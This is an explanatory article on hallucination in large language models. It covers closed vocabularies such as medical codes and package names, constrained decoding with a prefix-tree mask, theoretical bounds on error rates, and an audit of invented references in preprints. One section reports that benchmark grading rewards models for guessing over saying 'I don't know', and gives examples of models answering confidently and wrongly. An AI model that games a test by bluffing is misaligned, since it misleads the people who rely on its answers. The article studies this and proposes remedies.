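# Hallucination in large language models: invented terms, closed vocabularies and constrained decoding

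## Closed vocabularies and two kinds of hallucination

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer questions, write software and summarise documents. One persistent fault of these systems, usually called hallucination, is output that reads well but is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a strong open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

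Those birthdays were wrong, but each was a real date. Many practical tasks also require an answer from a fixed list, and a model can fail either by choosing the wrong item or by producing something that isn't on the list. For example, a hospital needs a diagnosis code that exists in the official classification, and a programmer needs a software package that somebody has published.

### How a language model writes

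Language models write text in tokens, which are short sequences of characters, often parts of words. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making models write valid programs, defines a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until a special end token is picked. Picking tokens this way is called decoding, and writing in which each token depends on the ones before it is called autoregressive generation.

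The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

A program that always chooses the most probable next word can produce a less probable sentence. Suchanek's lecture slides, *Constrained Decoding*, give an example about the dancer Josephine Baker, with one word per token. The opening "Josephine Baker" has probability 0.2. "Was" follows with probability 0.3, then "born" with 0.3, and the remaining words are certain, so "Josephine Baker was born in America" has probability 0.018. "Emigrated" is less likely than "was" to follow the opening, at 0.2, but "to" comes next with 0.5 and "France" is then certain, so "Josephine Baker emigrated to France" has probability 0.02. The program chooses "was" and therefore misses the more probable sentence.

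Older classification software can only pick from a fixed set of candidates. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) point out that a generative model builds its answer token by token, with no list of permitted answers, so it can produce an identifier that looks right but does not exist. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to label hospital notes with codes from SNOMED CT, a large system of clinical terms. When the models were given no candidate codes, between 11 and 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist.

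### Closed vocabularies

A closed vocabulary is a list of terms, fixed in advance, from which every answer must come. Any term on the list is valid, even if it is the wrong answer.

Such lists vary widely in size. A list of the world's countries has about two hundred names and fits easily into a prompt. The US National Library of Medicine indexes medical articles with some 31,000 subject headings. The American code set for hospital procedures has 79,258 codes, according to *ERRATA* for the October 2026 update, published by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The npm registry, from which JavaScript programmers install packages, holds more than five million names, too many for a prompt.

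A vocabulary that is "fixed in advance" is fixed only as of a particular date. The October update added 103 procedure codes and deleted 38, so a code that was valid in September may not be valid now. On npm, anybody with an email address can add a package name at any time.

### On the list, and right for the case

Suppose a library allows only three headings: *Kidney Calculi* (kidney stones), *Kidney Neoplasms* (kidney tumours) and *Heart Failure*. The list and the probabilities given later are made up. A model receives an article about kidney stones and must reply with one heading. We can distinguish four possible replies.

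| | Right for the article | Wrong for the article |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | *Kidney Calculi*: correct answer | *Kidney Neoplasms*: factual hallucination |
| Not on the list | *Kidney Stones*: vocabulary hallucination | *Kidney Failure*: vocabulary hallucination |

A vocabulary hallucination is a generated term that is not on the list it should come from. A factual hallucination is, in general, any plausible but false output. With a closed vocabulary, it is a term that is on the list but wrong for the case.

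A human reader would accept *Kidney Stones*, but a catalogue that files articles by heading can't file an article under it. The same thing happens with real codes. Born and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked for SNOMED CT codes, sometimes returned codes from LOINC, a different coding system. LOINC code 787-2 does mean the blood measurement MCV, but software that expects SNOMED CT can't use it.

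Researchers in several fields distinguish the two errors, but they use different terms. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) uses "package hallucination" for a reference to a software package that does not exist. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) separates "nonsense" hallucinations, which are non-existent codes, from "misuse" hallucinations, which are existing codes matched to the wrong content. Born and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for invented codes and classify valid but wrong ones as "alignment errors".

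Yu (2025) uses "zero-hallucination" in the full title of *Hybrid-Code v2*, which describes a system for assigning diagnosis codes. The zero covers only what Yu calls Type I, codes that are not in the classification. The system checks every proposed code against a stored list before releasing it, which blocks invented codes but not Type II errors, valid codes for conditions the patient does not have. Yu gives the precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) as 92% in the abstract and 88% in the introduction, so on either figure roughly one assigned code in ten was valid but wrong.

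### What a lookup can settle

Software can find a vocabulary hallucination by comparing a string with a list, without any medical knowledge or access to the article. Churilov checked package names against npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, by requesting each name and reading the status code, which is 200 if the package exists and 404 if it does not. A name counted as absent only if two separate services returned 404 in two rounds at least twelve hours apart.

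Checking a model's output against a closed vocabulary requires care in choosing the right list and the right date. Churilov judged each name as of the moment the model generated it, because someone could register an invented name later. He also had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of invented names because they came from correct import statements for packages whose import names differ from their registry names. Born and colleagues based their count on one edition of SNOMED CT, the US release of 1 March 2025.

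Nothing comparable exists for a factual hallucination. *Kidney Neoplasms* is a valid heading, so somebody has to read the article to find out that it is the wrong one. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 100 operation reports individually, took the hospital's final coding as their benchmark and settled discrepancies by consensus with the hospital's coders. In their study, a nonsense code is easy to catch, but a misused one can enter the hospital's coding unnoticed. Factual errors also vary in degree. *OAEI-LLM-T* (2025), a dataset for ontology matching (the task of finding which entries in two systems of terms mean the same), has separate categories for answers that are too broad, too narrow, irrelevant or merely disputable.

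### The standard taxonomies

General work on hallucination classifies errors with two other pairs of terms, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents both. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, for example when a regulator approves a vaccine in the source article but rejects it in the summary. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input neither supports nor refutes. The second pair separates factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the instructions or the supplied material.

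These definitions are not settled. In the *HalluLens* benchmark paper, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine "extrinsic" hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and treat factuality as a separate issue from hallucination. Under their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. They argue that factuality needs an oracle, a source of truth outside the model, and that people may disagree about what the oracle should be.

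Neither pair matches the table of headings. If the prompt contains the three headings, *Kidney Stones* contradicts the input, which makes it intrinsic and a failure of faithfulness. If the prompt leaves the list out and asks for a heading from memory, the same answer is extrinsic, a false guess about what the list contains. *Kidney Neoplasms* contradicts the article and would normally count as intrinsic. With numeric codes even that is unclear, since a model may correctly identify stones and then give the code for tumours, which is an error about the coding system and not about the article. *OAEI-LLM-T* also drops the split between factuality and faithfulness as unworkable for its task. A closed vocabulary does settle one half of the problem, because anyone can check whether a term is on the list.

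### From tokens to an invented heading

In the toy example, each word of a heading is one token, and the model always stops after two tokens. For the article on kidney stones, the first token is "Kidney" with probability 0.8, "Heart" with 0.1 and "Urinary" with 0.1. After "Kidney", the second token is "Stones" with probability 0.35, "Calculi" with 0.30, "Failure" with 0.25 and "Neoplasms" with 0.10.

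*Kidney Failure* then has probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. It is not on the list, although "Kidney" begins two of the valid headings and "Failure" ends the third. *Kidney Stones*, at 0.28, is more probable than any valid heading. The most probable valid heading is *Kidney Calculi*, at 0.24.

Real systems recombine familiar pieces in much the same way. *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* describes a model that, even after extra training on dental billing, produced codes such as "CDT-K0409", which follow the pattern of real codes but do not exist. Cleaner training text would not fix this, since Kalai and colleagues prove that training leads to errors even when the text contains none.

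### One mask step by hand

Constrained decoding is generation in which, at every step, the model may choose only tokens that can still lead to an allowed output. To know which tokens those are, software can store the list as a prefix tree, or trie, which keeps terms by their shared beginnings:

```
start
├── Kidney
│   ├── Calculi     (end)
│   └── Neoplasms   (end)
└── Heart
    └── Failure     (end)
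```

The software follows the tokens already written from the start, and the branches it reaches are the allowed next tokens. After "Kidney", these are "Calculi" and "Neoplasms". The end marks are there because one term can be the beginning of another, as "Guinea" is of "Guinea-Bissau". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule that the end token is allowed only when the text so far is a complete valid string.

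The mask is the operation that sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Write *h* for the text so far, *A(h)* for the set of allowed next tokens and *p* for the model's own probabilities. The masked probability of an allowed token *t* is

$$q(t \mid h) = \frac{p(t \mid h)}{\sum_{u \in A(h)} p(u \mid h)}$$

and that of any other token is zero. The denominator is the total probability of the allowed tokens, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the "feasible mass". After "Kidney" it is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

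| Next token after "Kidney" | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | 0.35 | 0 |
| Calculi | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| Failure | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neoplasms | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

In practice, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, the software sets the logarithm of each forbidden token's probability to minus infinity, which makes the probability zero. The hard part is finding the allowed tokens fast enough when the list is long.

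The mask prevents *Kidney Stones* and *Kidney Failure* from appearing. It raises the probability of the right heading from 0.30 to 0.75 and that of the remaining wrong one from 0.10 to 0.25. The odds between them remain three to one because the mask adds information only about the list, not about the article.

If the article were about kidney failure, no heading on the list would be right, but the mask would still force the model to choose one. Unless the list had an entry such as "none of these", the mask would replace an invented heading, which a lookup can catch, with a real but wrong one, which it can't. The mask also ignores how probable the rest of each term is, so according to *GrammarRL* (2026) its results differ from the model's own probabilities restricted to valid outputs.

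### Where one can intervene

Researchers usually group remedies for hallucination by technique. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) lists four families: changing the training, retrieving documents during use, rewording the prompt, and checking the finished output. For a closed vocabulary, it is more useful to group remedies by when the list of allowed terms enters the process, which can happen at three points.

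A closed vocabulary can be introduced before the model writes anything, through training or the prompt. This changes the model's probabilities but doesn't rule out any output. Lehmann and colleagues gave GPT-5 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the German procedure codes. When they attached the 662-page official catalogue, hallucinations of both kinds fell from 105 to 51 over 100 reports, but the number of correctly coded reports stayed at 44. When they also added coding rules and sample phrases, that number rose to 86 and hallucinations fell to 6. The test covered one type of surgery at one hospital, but the pattern makes sense because a catalogue lists codes without explaining when to use them. A shorter list may work better against invented codes. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models with search results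 in the prompt, and invented codes nearly disappeared for most of them. The researchers suspect the search results were the reason but did not test this.

The second point is the decoding step, where the mask operates. The mask guarantees that every finished answer is a term on the list. Using the mask requires control over how the software picks tokens, which someone typing into a chat window does not have.

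The last opportunity comes after the model has written freely. Software looks up the result and either rejects it, as Yu's system does, or replaces it with the closest valid term, a method called post-hoc mapping. Mapping can work very well for *Kidney Stones*, since *Kidney Calculi* means the same thing. But *Kidney Failure* shares one word with each of the three headings, and all three are wrong if the article is about kidney failure.

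## Made-up birthdays: why training on true text still yields false answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The model could have avoided these errors by declining to answer.

Even a model trained on text without mistakes makes such errors. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which software adjusts the model until it predicts the text well. This produces a base model, which is turned into an assistant in later stages, together called post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how many false statements a base model will write if it predicts true text well.

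### Judging a statement and writing one

The proof connects writing to the easier task of judging. It divides a set of plausible strings into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. A judge receives one string at a time and has to label it as valid or not. Half of the strings come from the true text that supplies the training examples, and the other half are picked at random from the errors, with each error equally likely. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. A judge who flips a coin gets half of the labels wrong.

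Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to accept a string if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. For every base model, the following then holds:

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that a string the model writes is an error.
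- err_iiv is the share of strings that the model mislabels when it acts as the judge.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares the model's output with the true text. Take all the strings that the judge accepts, find what share of the true text they make up and what share of the model's output, and δ is the difference between the two.

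This follows from the two mistakes a judge can make. If it accepts an error, the model gives that string a probability above 1/|*E*|. So if it accepts a tenth of all errors, those strings must make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. The judge can also reject valid strings. If the rejected ones make up a fifth of the true text and δ is zero, then rejected strings, valid or not, also make up a fifth of the model's output. Valid strings can't fill much of that fifth, since there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears because valid strings and errors each make up half of the judge's test.

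### A world of 1,000 birthdays

In an example with invented numbers, the world has 1,000 people, and true text mentions each of them equally often, always in the form "X was born on D". With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model's training examples mention 800 of the people. It has learned those birthdays perfectly but has no information about the other 200, so it spreads its probability for each of them evenly over all the dates.

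For a person it knows, the model gives the true statement a probability of 1/1,000. For a person it doesn't know, each date gets 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000. As a judge, the model therefore accepts the 800 birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else. It makes no mistakes on the errors, but it wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid strings. These make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The accepted statements are 80% of the true text and 80% of the model's output, so δ is zero. The bound is

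$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.1 - \frac{1{,}000}{364{,}000} - 0 \approx 0.197$$

The model writes about an unknown person a fifth of the time and gives the wrong date in 364 out of 365 of those cases, so its true error rate is 0.199.

### Calibration

If the model instead wrote "I don't know X's birthday" for each of the 200 people, its error rate would be zero. The bound allows this because δ would rise to 0.2. The judge would accept everything the model writes but only 80% of the true text, which in this example contains no such admissions.

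A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the property that probabilities match frequencies. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, explain calibration with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A forecaster who gives the annual average every day is also calibrated, but the forecasts aren't very useful. The model in the example resembles the second forecaster when it writes about people it has no information about.

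Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of this loss when one scales the probabilities of all accepted strings up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would predict the text better, so training has not finished. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions fit this, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

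So the theorem implies that a base model that predicts well will make errors wherever the facts are impossible to work out, but not that hallucination is inevitable for every system.

### Facts seen once

In practice, nobody can list all the birthdays that a training text leaves out, but Kalai and Vempala found a way to estimate their share from the text itself. They used the Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next example will be something new as the share of examples so far that occurred exactly once.

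The share of statements that occur only once in a random sample estimates how much true text is about facts the sample missed. This works because a statement removed at random from the sample is new to the rest only if it occurred once. In the world of 1,000 birthdays, a random sample of 1,600 statements would typically mention about 800 people, around 320 of them only once. Dividing 320 by 1,600 gives 20%, which is the share of true text about the 200 or so people the sample missed.

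Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that every fact in the training text is true, and that nothing in the text helps to tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. With probability of at least 99%, a model trained on *n* documents then satisfies

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \frac{\text{facts seen once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - 300 \cdot \frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

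This version of the bound is not useful for birthdays. Each true date has 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero unless nearly every fact appears only once. The bound is better suited to facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate which sandwich, where, when and why. If half of the posts about such lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

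The 2025 paper repairs this. It also covers questions put to the model, as well as training text that contains "I don't know". For facts without any pattern, its bound is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, sr is the share whose question is answered only once in the training data, and |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. With 100 million examples, sr at 20% and a calibrated model, the bound for birthdays is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. As *N* grows, the third term approaches zero, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of facts appear only once, the error rate is at least about 20%. They also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about sr, so the bound can't be much higher.

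The result explains why some facts are at less risk than others. Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Sums follow rules that a model can learn. Titles of published papers also tend to appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent references, and they suspect other causes, such as limited capacity.

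### From birthdays to a list

Whether a term belongs to a closed vocabulary is an Is-It-Valid question. The valid strings are the terms in the vocabulary, and the errors are all other plausible strings.

Suppose a classification uses 50,000 of the million six-digit numbers as codes, with no pattern to which ones. The training text contains 30,000 of them. The other 20,000 are rare and make up only 10% of the codes people write. A calibrated base model gives that 10% to numbers it hasn't seen, spread evenly over all 970,000 of them. Of these, 950,000 aren't codes, so about 9.8% of the codes the model writes won't exist. The general bound gives only 4.7% here, because the ratio of valid strings to errors is no longer tiny.

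Rare terms cause these errors because they appear in the training text once or not at all. Tests on medical codes find that models recall rare codes worse. Subject headings are less arbitrary than numbers, so training on *Kidney Neoplasms* and *Liver Neoplasms* gives a model some basis for predicting a similar heading for another organ. But predicting from the pattern also produces *Kidney Failure*, which isn't on the toy list from earlier.

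When someone asks for the code for a particular disease, the errors include real codes for other diseases. The theorem limits the total of vocabulary and factual hallucinations, not each type separately. The share of each depends on what fraction of plausible strings are on the list. With the six-digit codes, about 5% of wrong blind guesses will be real codes for other diseases. If the classification used 900,000 of the million numbers, that figure would be 90%, and checking whether a code exists would catch few of the errors.

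### The price of remembering a list

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that even training a model on the complete list runs into a different limit, memory. They treat the model as a membership tester that receives a string and returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the string is on the list. Any string not on the list counts as false, as with a closed vocabulary. The terms on the list are random and very few compared with all possible strings.

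With limited memory, a model could forget some terms, or it could give every string a cautious middling score. Guo and Li show that neither is the best use of the memory if the usual logarithmic loss measures the errors. The best tester gives all the terms on the list the same high score. It gives most other strings a score of zero, but a fraction *q* of them get exactly the same high score as the real terms. The memory required is

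$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits per term}$$

A tester could store a short fingerprint of each term instead of the term itself. Ten bits allow 1,024 fingerprints, so roughly one in 1,024 strings that aren't on the list will match a given term's fingerprint by accident. Computer scientists have long used a similar device, the Bloom filter, which accepts everything on a list along with a small share of other strings.

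A small *q* can still mean a lot of false terms. For a list of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, the tester at ten bits per number would also accept nearly ten billion numbers that aren't on the list. It would need about 30 bits per number to reduce the false ones to about 10,000, as many as the real ones. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the false numbers have the same score as the true ones, so any threshold that removes them removes the whole list.

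Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks that they trained from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some strings that weren't on the list scored as high as those that were. They then trained Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers and, separately, on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The models needed 14 to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Real ISBNs contain regularities such as publishers' prefixes, but the models did no better on them than on the random numbers, because the false ISBNs in the test had the same prefixes.

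In the birthday explanation, the model hasn't seen the fact often enough, whereas here it has seen the entire list and still accepts strings that aren't on it. I don't think the size of modern models rules this out, because a model with billions of parameters may devote very few of them to one list. In the Qwen experiments, the parameters that Guo and Li trained stored at most 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits in the small networks. The theorem is about judging strings, and it doesn't predict how often a model will write false ones. A list is easy to store in a file on disk, though, since 10,000 numbers at 30 bits each take up less than 40 kilobytes.

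### Two refinements from 2026

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in true text. Without that assumption, their bound gets weaker as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, address this with a bound that doesn't include the size of the training text. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model can't hallucinate without innovating, since all the training data are true. Conversely, they prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, at a rate close to its rate of innovation if truths are rare enough among the unseen statements.

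The proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails when software has a list of valid codes, because the list shows which unseen codes are real. If a mask restricts the model to codes on the list, the model can write a code that wasn't in its training data with no risk that the code doesn't exist.

The assumption also fails when the data has patterns. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the assumption leaves practically no room for a model to discover anything. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that have a fair chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should make one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and the models made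 more correct new proposals when more of the training facts appeared only once. So the number of facts seen once also indicates how many true things a model can say that it was never taught. If a vocabulary has regular names, some of the model's guesses will be right.

### Why guessing survives post-training

A model loses calibration in post-training anyway, so developers could use that stage to teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Under this 0-1 grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for declining to answer.

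Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If *t* is the confidence above which a model should answer, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). Someone with a chance *c* of being right can then expect a score of

$$c - (1 - c) \cdot \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. Suppose *t* is 0.75, so that a mistake costs 3 points. With a 70% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, and it's better to abstain for zero points. With an 80% chance, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

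The effect on a ranking can be large. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know 60 of the answers. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 60 | 28 |
| 3 (*t* = 0.75) | 60 | −44 |
| 9 (*t* = 0.9) | 60 | −260 |

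This happens with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this pair as an example and then test whether stated penalties would change what developers choose to adopt. They took a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent, and applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard would leave it out. With the scoring rule written into each question, the safeguard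 improved the score of every model at every penalty. (When wrong answers cost nothing, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

The same incentive applies to closed vocabularies. If a hospital scores a coding system only by the number of correct codes, the system can raise its score by filling in every field.

### Are incentives the root cause?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, think Kalai and colleagues have the wrong diagnosis. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, must always produce another token and has no internal way to register that a fact is missing. A low probability means that a string has little precedent in the training text, not that the model recognizes it doesn't know. In their view, better grading would change how the model sounds without giving it access to the truth, and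 only an outside checker can help. Theirs compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails, and they report that it prevented all false answers.

This objection is partly mistaken. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of the errors to pretraining and use incentives to explain why they persist. A model that has to produce tokens can also produce "I don't know", and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that it can learn to do so as a pattern. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain in this way.

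The disagreement is about whether a model can abstain in the right places, and some evidence suggests it can. Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default, according to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026). A signal for familiar names switches the circuit off, which leads to errors when the name is familiar but the model doesn't have the answer. In the test with stated penalties, all four models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AA-Omniscience benchmark recorded that rate for Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. It's hard to see how a model could reach that rate without declining many of the questions it would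 have got wrong.

However, the signal is far from perfect. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the 2026 test scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had never answered, even though the question stated the penalty for a mistake. I think the memory theorem is a more serious problem for the incentive account than the argument about transformers is. If some false strings have exactly the same score as true ones, no penalty can teach the model to withhold the false ones and still give the true ones. Asking twice might not help either, since a confident false answer could come out the same both times. Nobody has measured how many errors in commercial models are of this kind.

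A checker with a store of correct facts unsurprisingly catches false claims about those facts. This is a weak argument about language models in general, because no such store covers everything people ask, but it's a good one for a closed vocabulary, where the complete store exists.

### What the theorems leave out

The bound on facts seen once applies only to arbitrary facts. DeepSeek-V3 also failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering "2" or "3" across ten attempts. The model processes tokens rather than letters, though it wasn't missing any fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

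*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects several proofs of a different type that every language model must hallucinate. One is based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer in all cases. These proofs concern models that must answer an unlimited range of questions, whereas any computer can check a finite list.

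The largest omission is models that can look things up. A base model is limited by what it can learn and store, and a database adds information from outside. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Guo and Li also expect retrieval to help, because the model is then no longer limited by its own memory. But the argument about grading still applies, because a model trained under 0-1 grading still gains by guessing when a search finds nothing.

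With a closed vocabulary, picking the right term from the list remains a multiple-choice question, and Kalai and colleagues have a bound for that case as well. If exactly one of *C* choices is right and the model can't abstain, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \cdot \text{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest share of right and wrong choices that any model of the same family would mislabel as a judge, whatever its threshold. There is no calibration term, so post-training can't get around this bound by giving up calibration. Suppose a library allows three headings and even the best judge of this type mislabels 15% of the pairs of article and heading. Then at least 20% of the headings the model assigns will be wrong, and every one of them will be on the list.

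## Invented references: from papers that do not exist to papers that do not fit

We can treat the published literature as a very long list of papers. Readers assume that a cited paper is on the list and supports the sentence citing it, as noted in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet* reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Anyone can check whether a paper is on the list by searching for its title. The list isn't fully closed, because new papers appear every day and no index contains all of them.

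Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason why models must invent references, but early chatbots often did. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Invented references often combine pieces of real ones, much as *Kidney Failure* combines pieces of valid headings. According to Nature, the head of one checking company calls them "Frankenstein" citations.

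### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and from a 10% sample of journal articles in PubMed Central. They counted a reference as invented only if no work with its title existed.

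Software looked up each title in an index built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. As Zhao and colleagues explain in their supplement, it accepted a record if one of three things was true:

- The two titles differed by at most three single-character edits.
- The longer title began or ended with the shorter one.
- The differences came to no more than a tenth of the titles' combined length.

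This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were news articles or reports, or had titles the software had extracted wrongly. GPT-4o-mini removed the non-academic ones and extracted the titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

A reference that matches no database record can still be real, because databases have gaps and authors make mistakes. References to nonexistent papers are also older than chatbots. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses one with 43 citations in Google Scholar and warns against assuming that a language model invented it.

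Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label individual references as invented. They used the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the unmatched share was fairly stable, as a baseline for ordinary errors. Anything above that baseline counts as invention. The estimated number of invented references in month *t* is

$$N_t = R_t \times \varepsilon_t$$

where *R_t* is the number of references that month and *ε_t* is the rise since November 2022 in the probability that a reference is unmatched, after allowing for differences between the journals cited. Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.7% are now. A month with a million references then contains about 4,000 invented ones, and four in seven unmatched references are inventions. To test this reasoning, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged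 to be invented agreed with the estimate in all four.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references. This figure is approximate because the data end in August and a fitted growth curve supplies the last four months. It is probably too low, because the audit left out the 18.2% of references that had no title. The audit also treated a title as real if Google Scholar listed at least three citations to it, so the non-existent paper with 43 citations would have counted as real.

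### Where they cluster and what gets through

Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. This pattern looks more like authors accepting a few suggestions unchecked than a small number of entirely fake papers.

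Solo authors and small teams had higher rates, as did less experienced researchers. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The invented references tended to credit prominent scientists. Listed authors who were real people had on average 69% more publications than authors listed on comparable real references. This would be expected if models reuse the names that appear most often in their training data.

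ArXiv's moderators don't normally check reference lists, but they reject many of the worst papers. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Since far more papers are accepted than rejected, an estimated 78.8% of invented references appeared in accepted papers.

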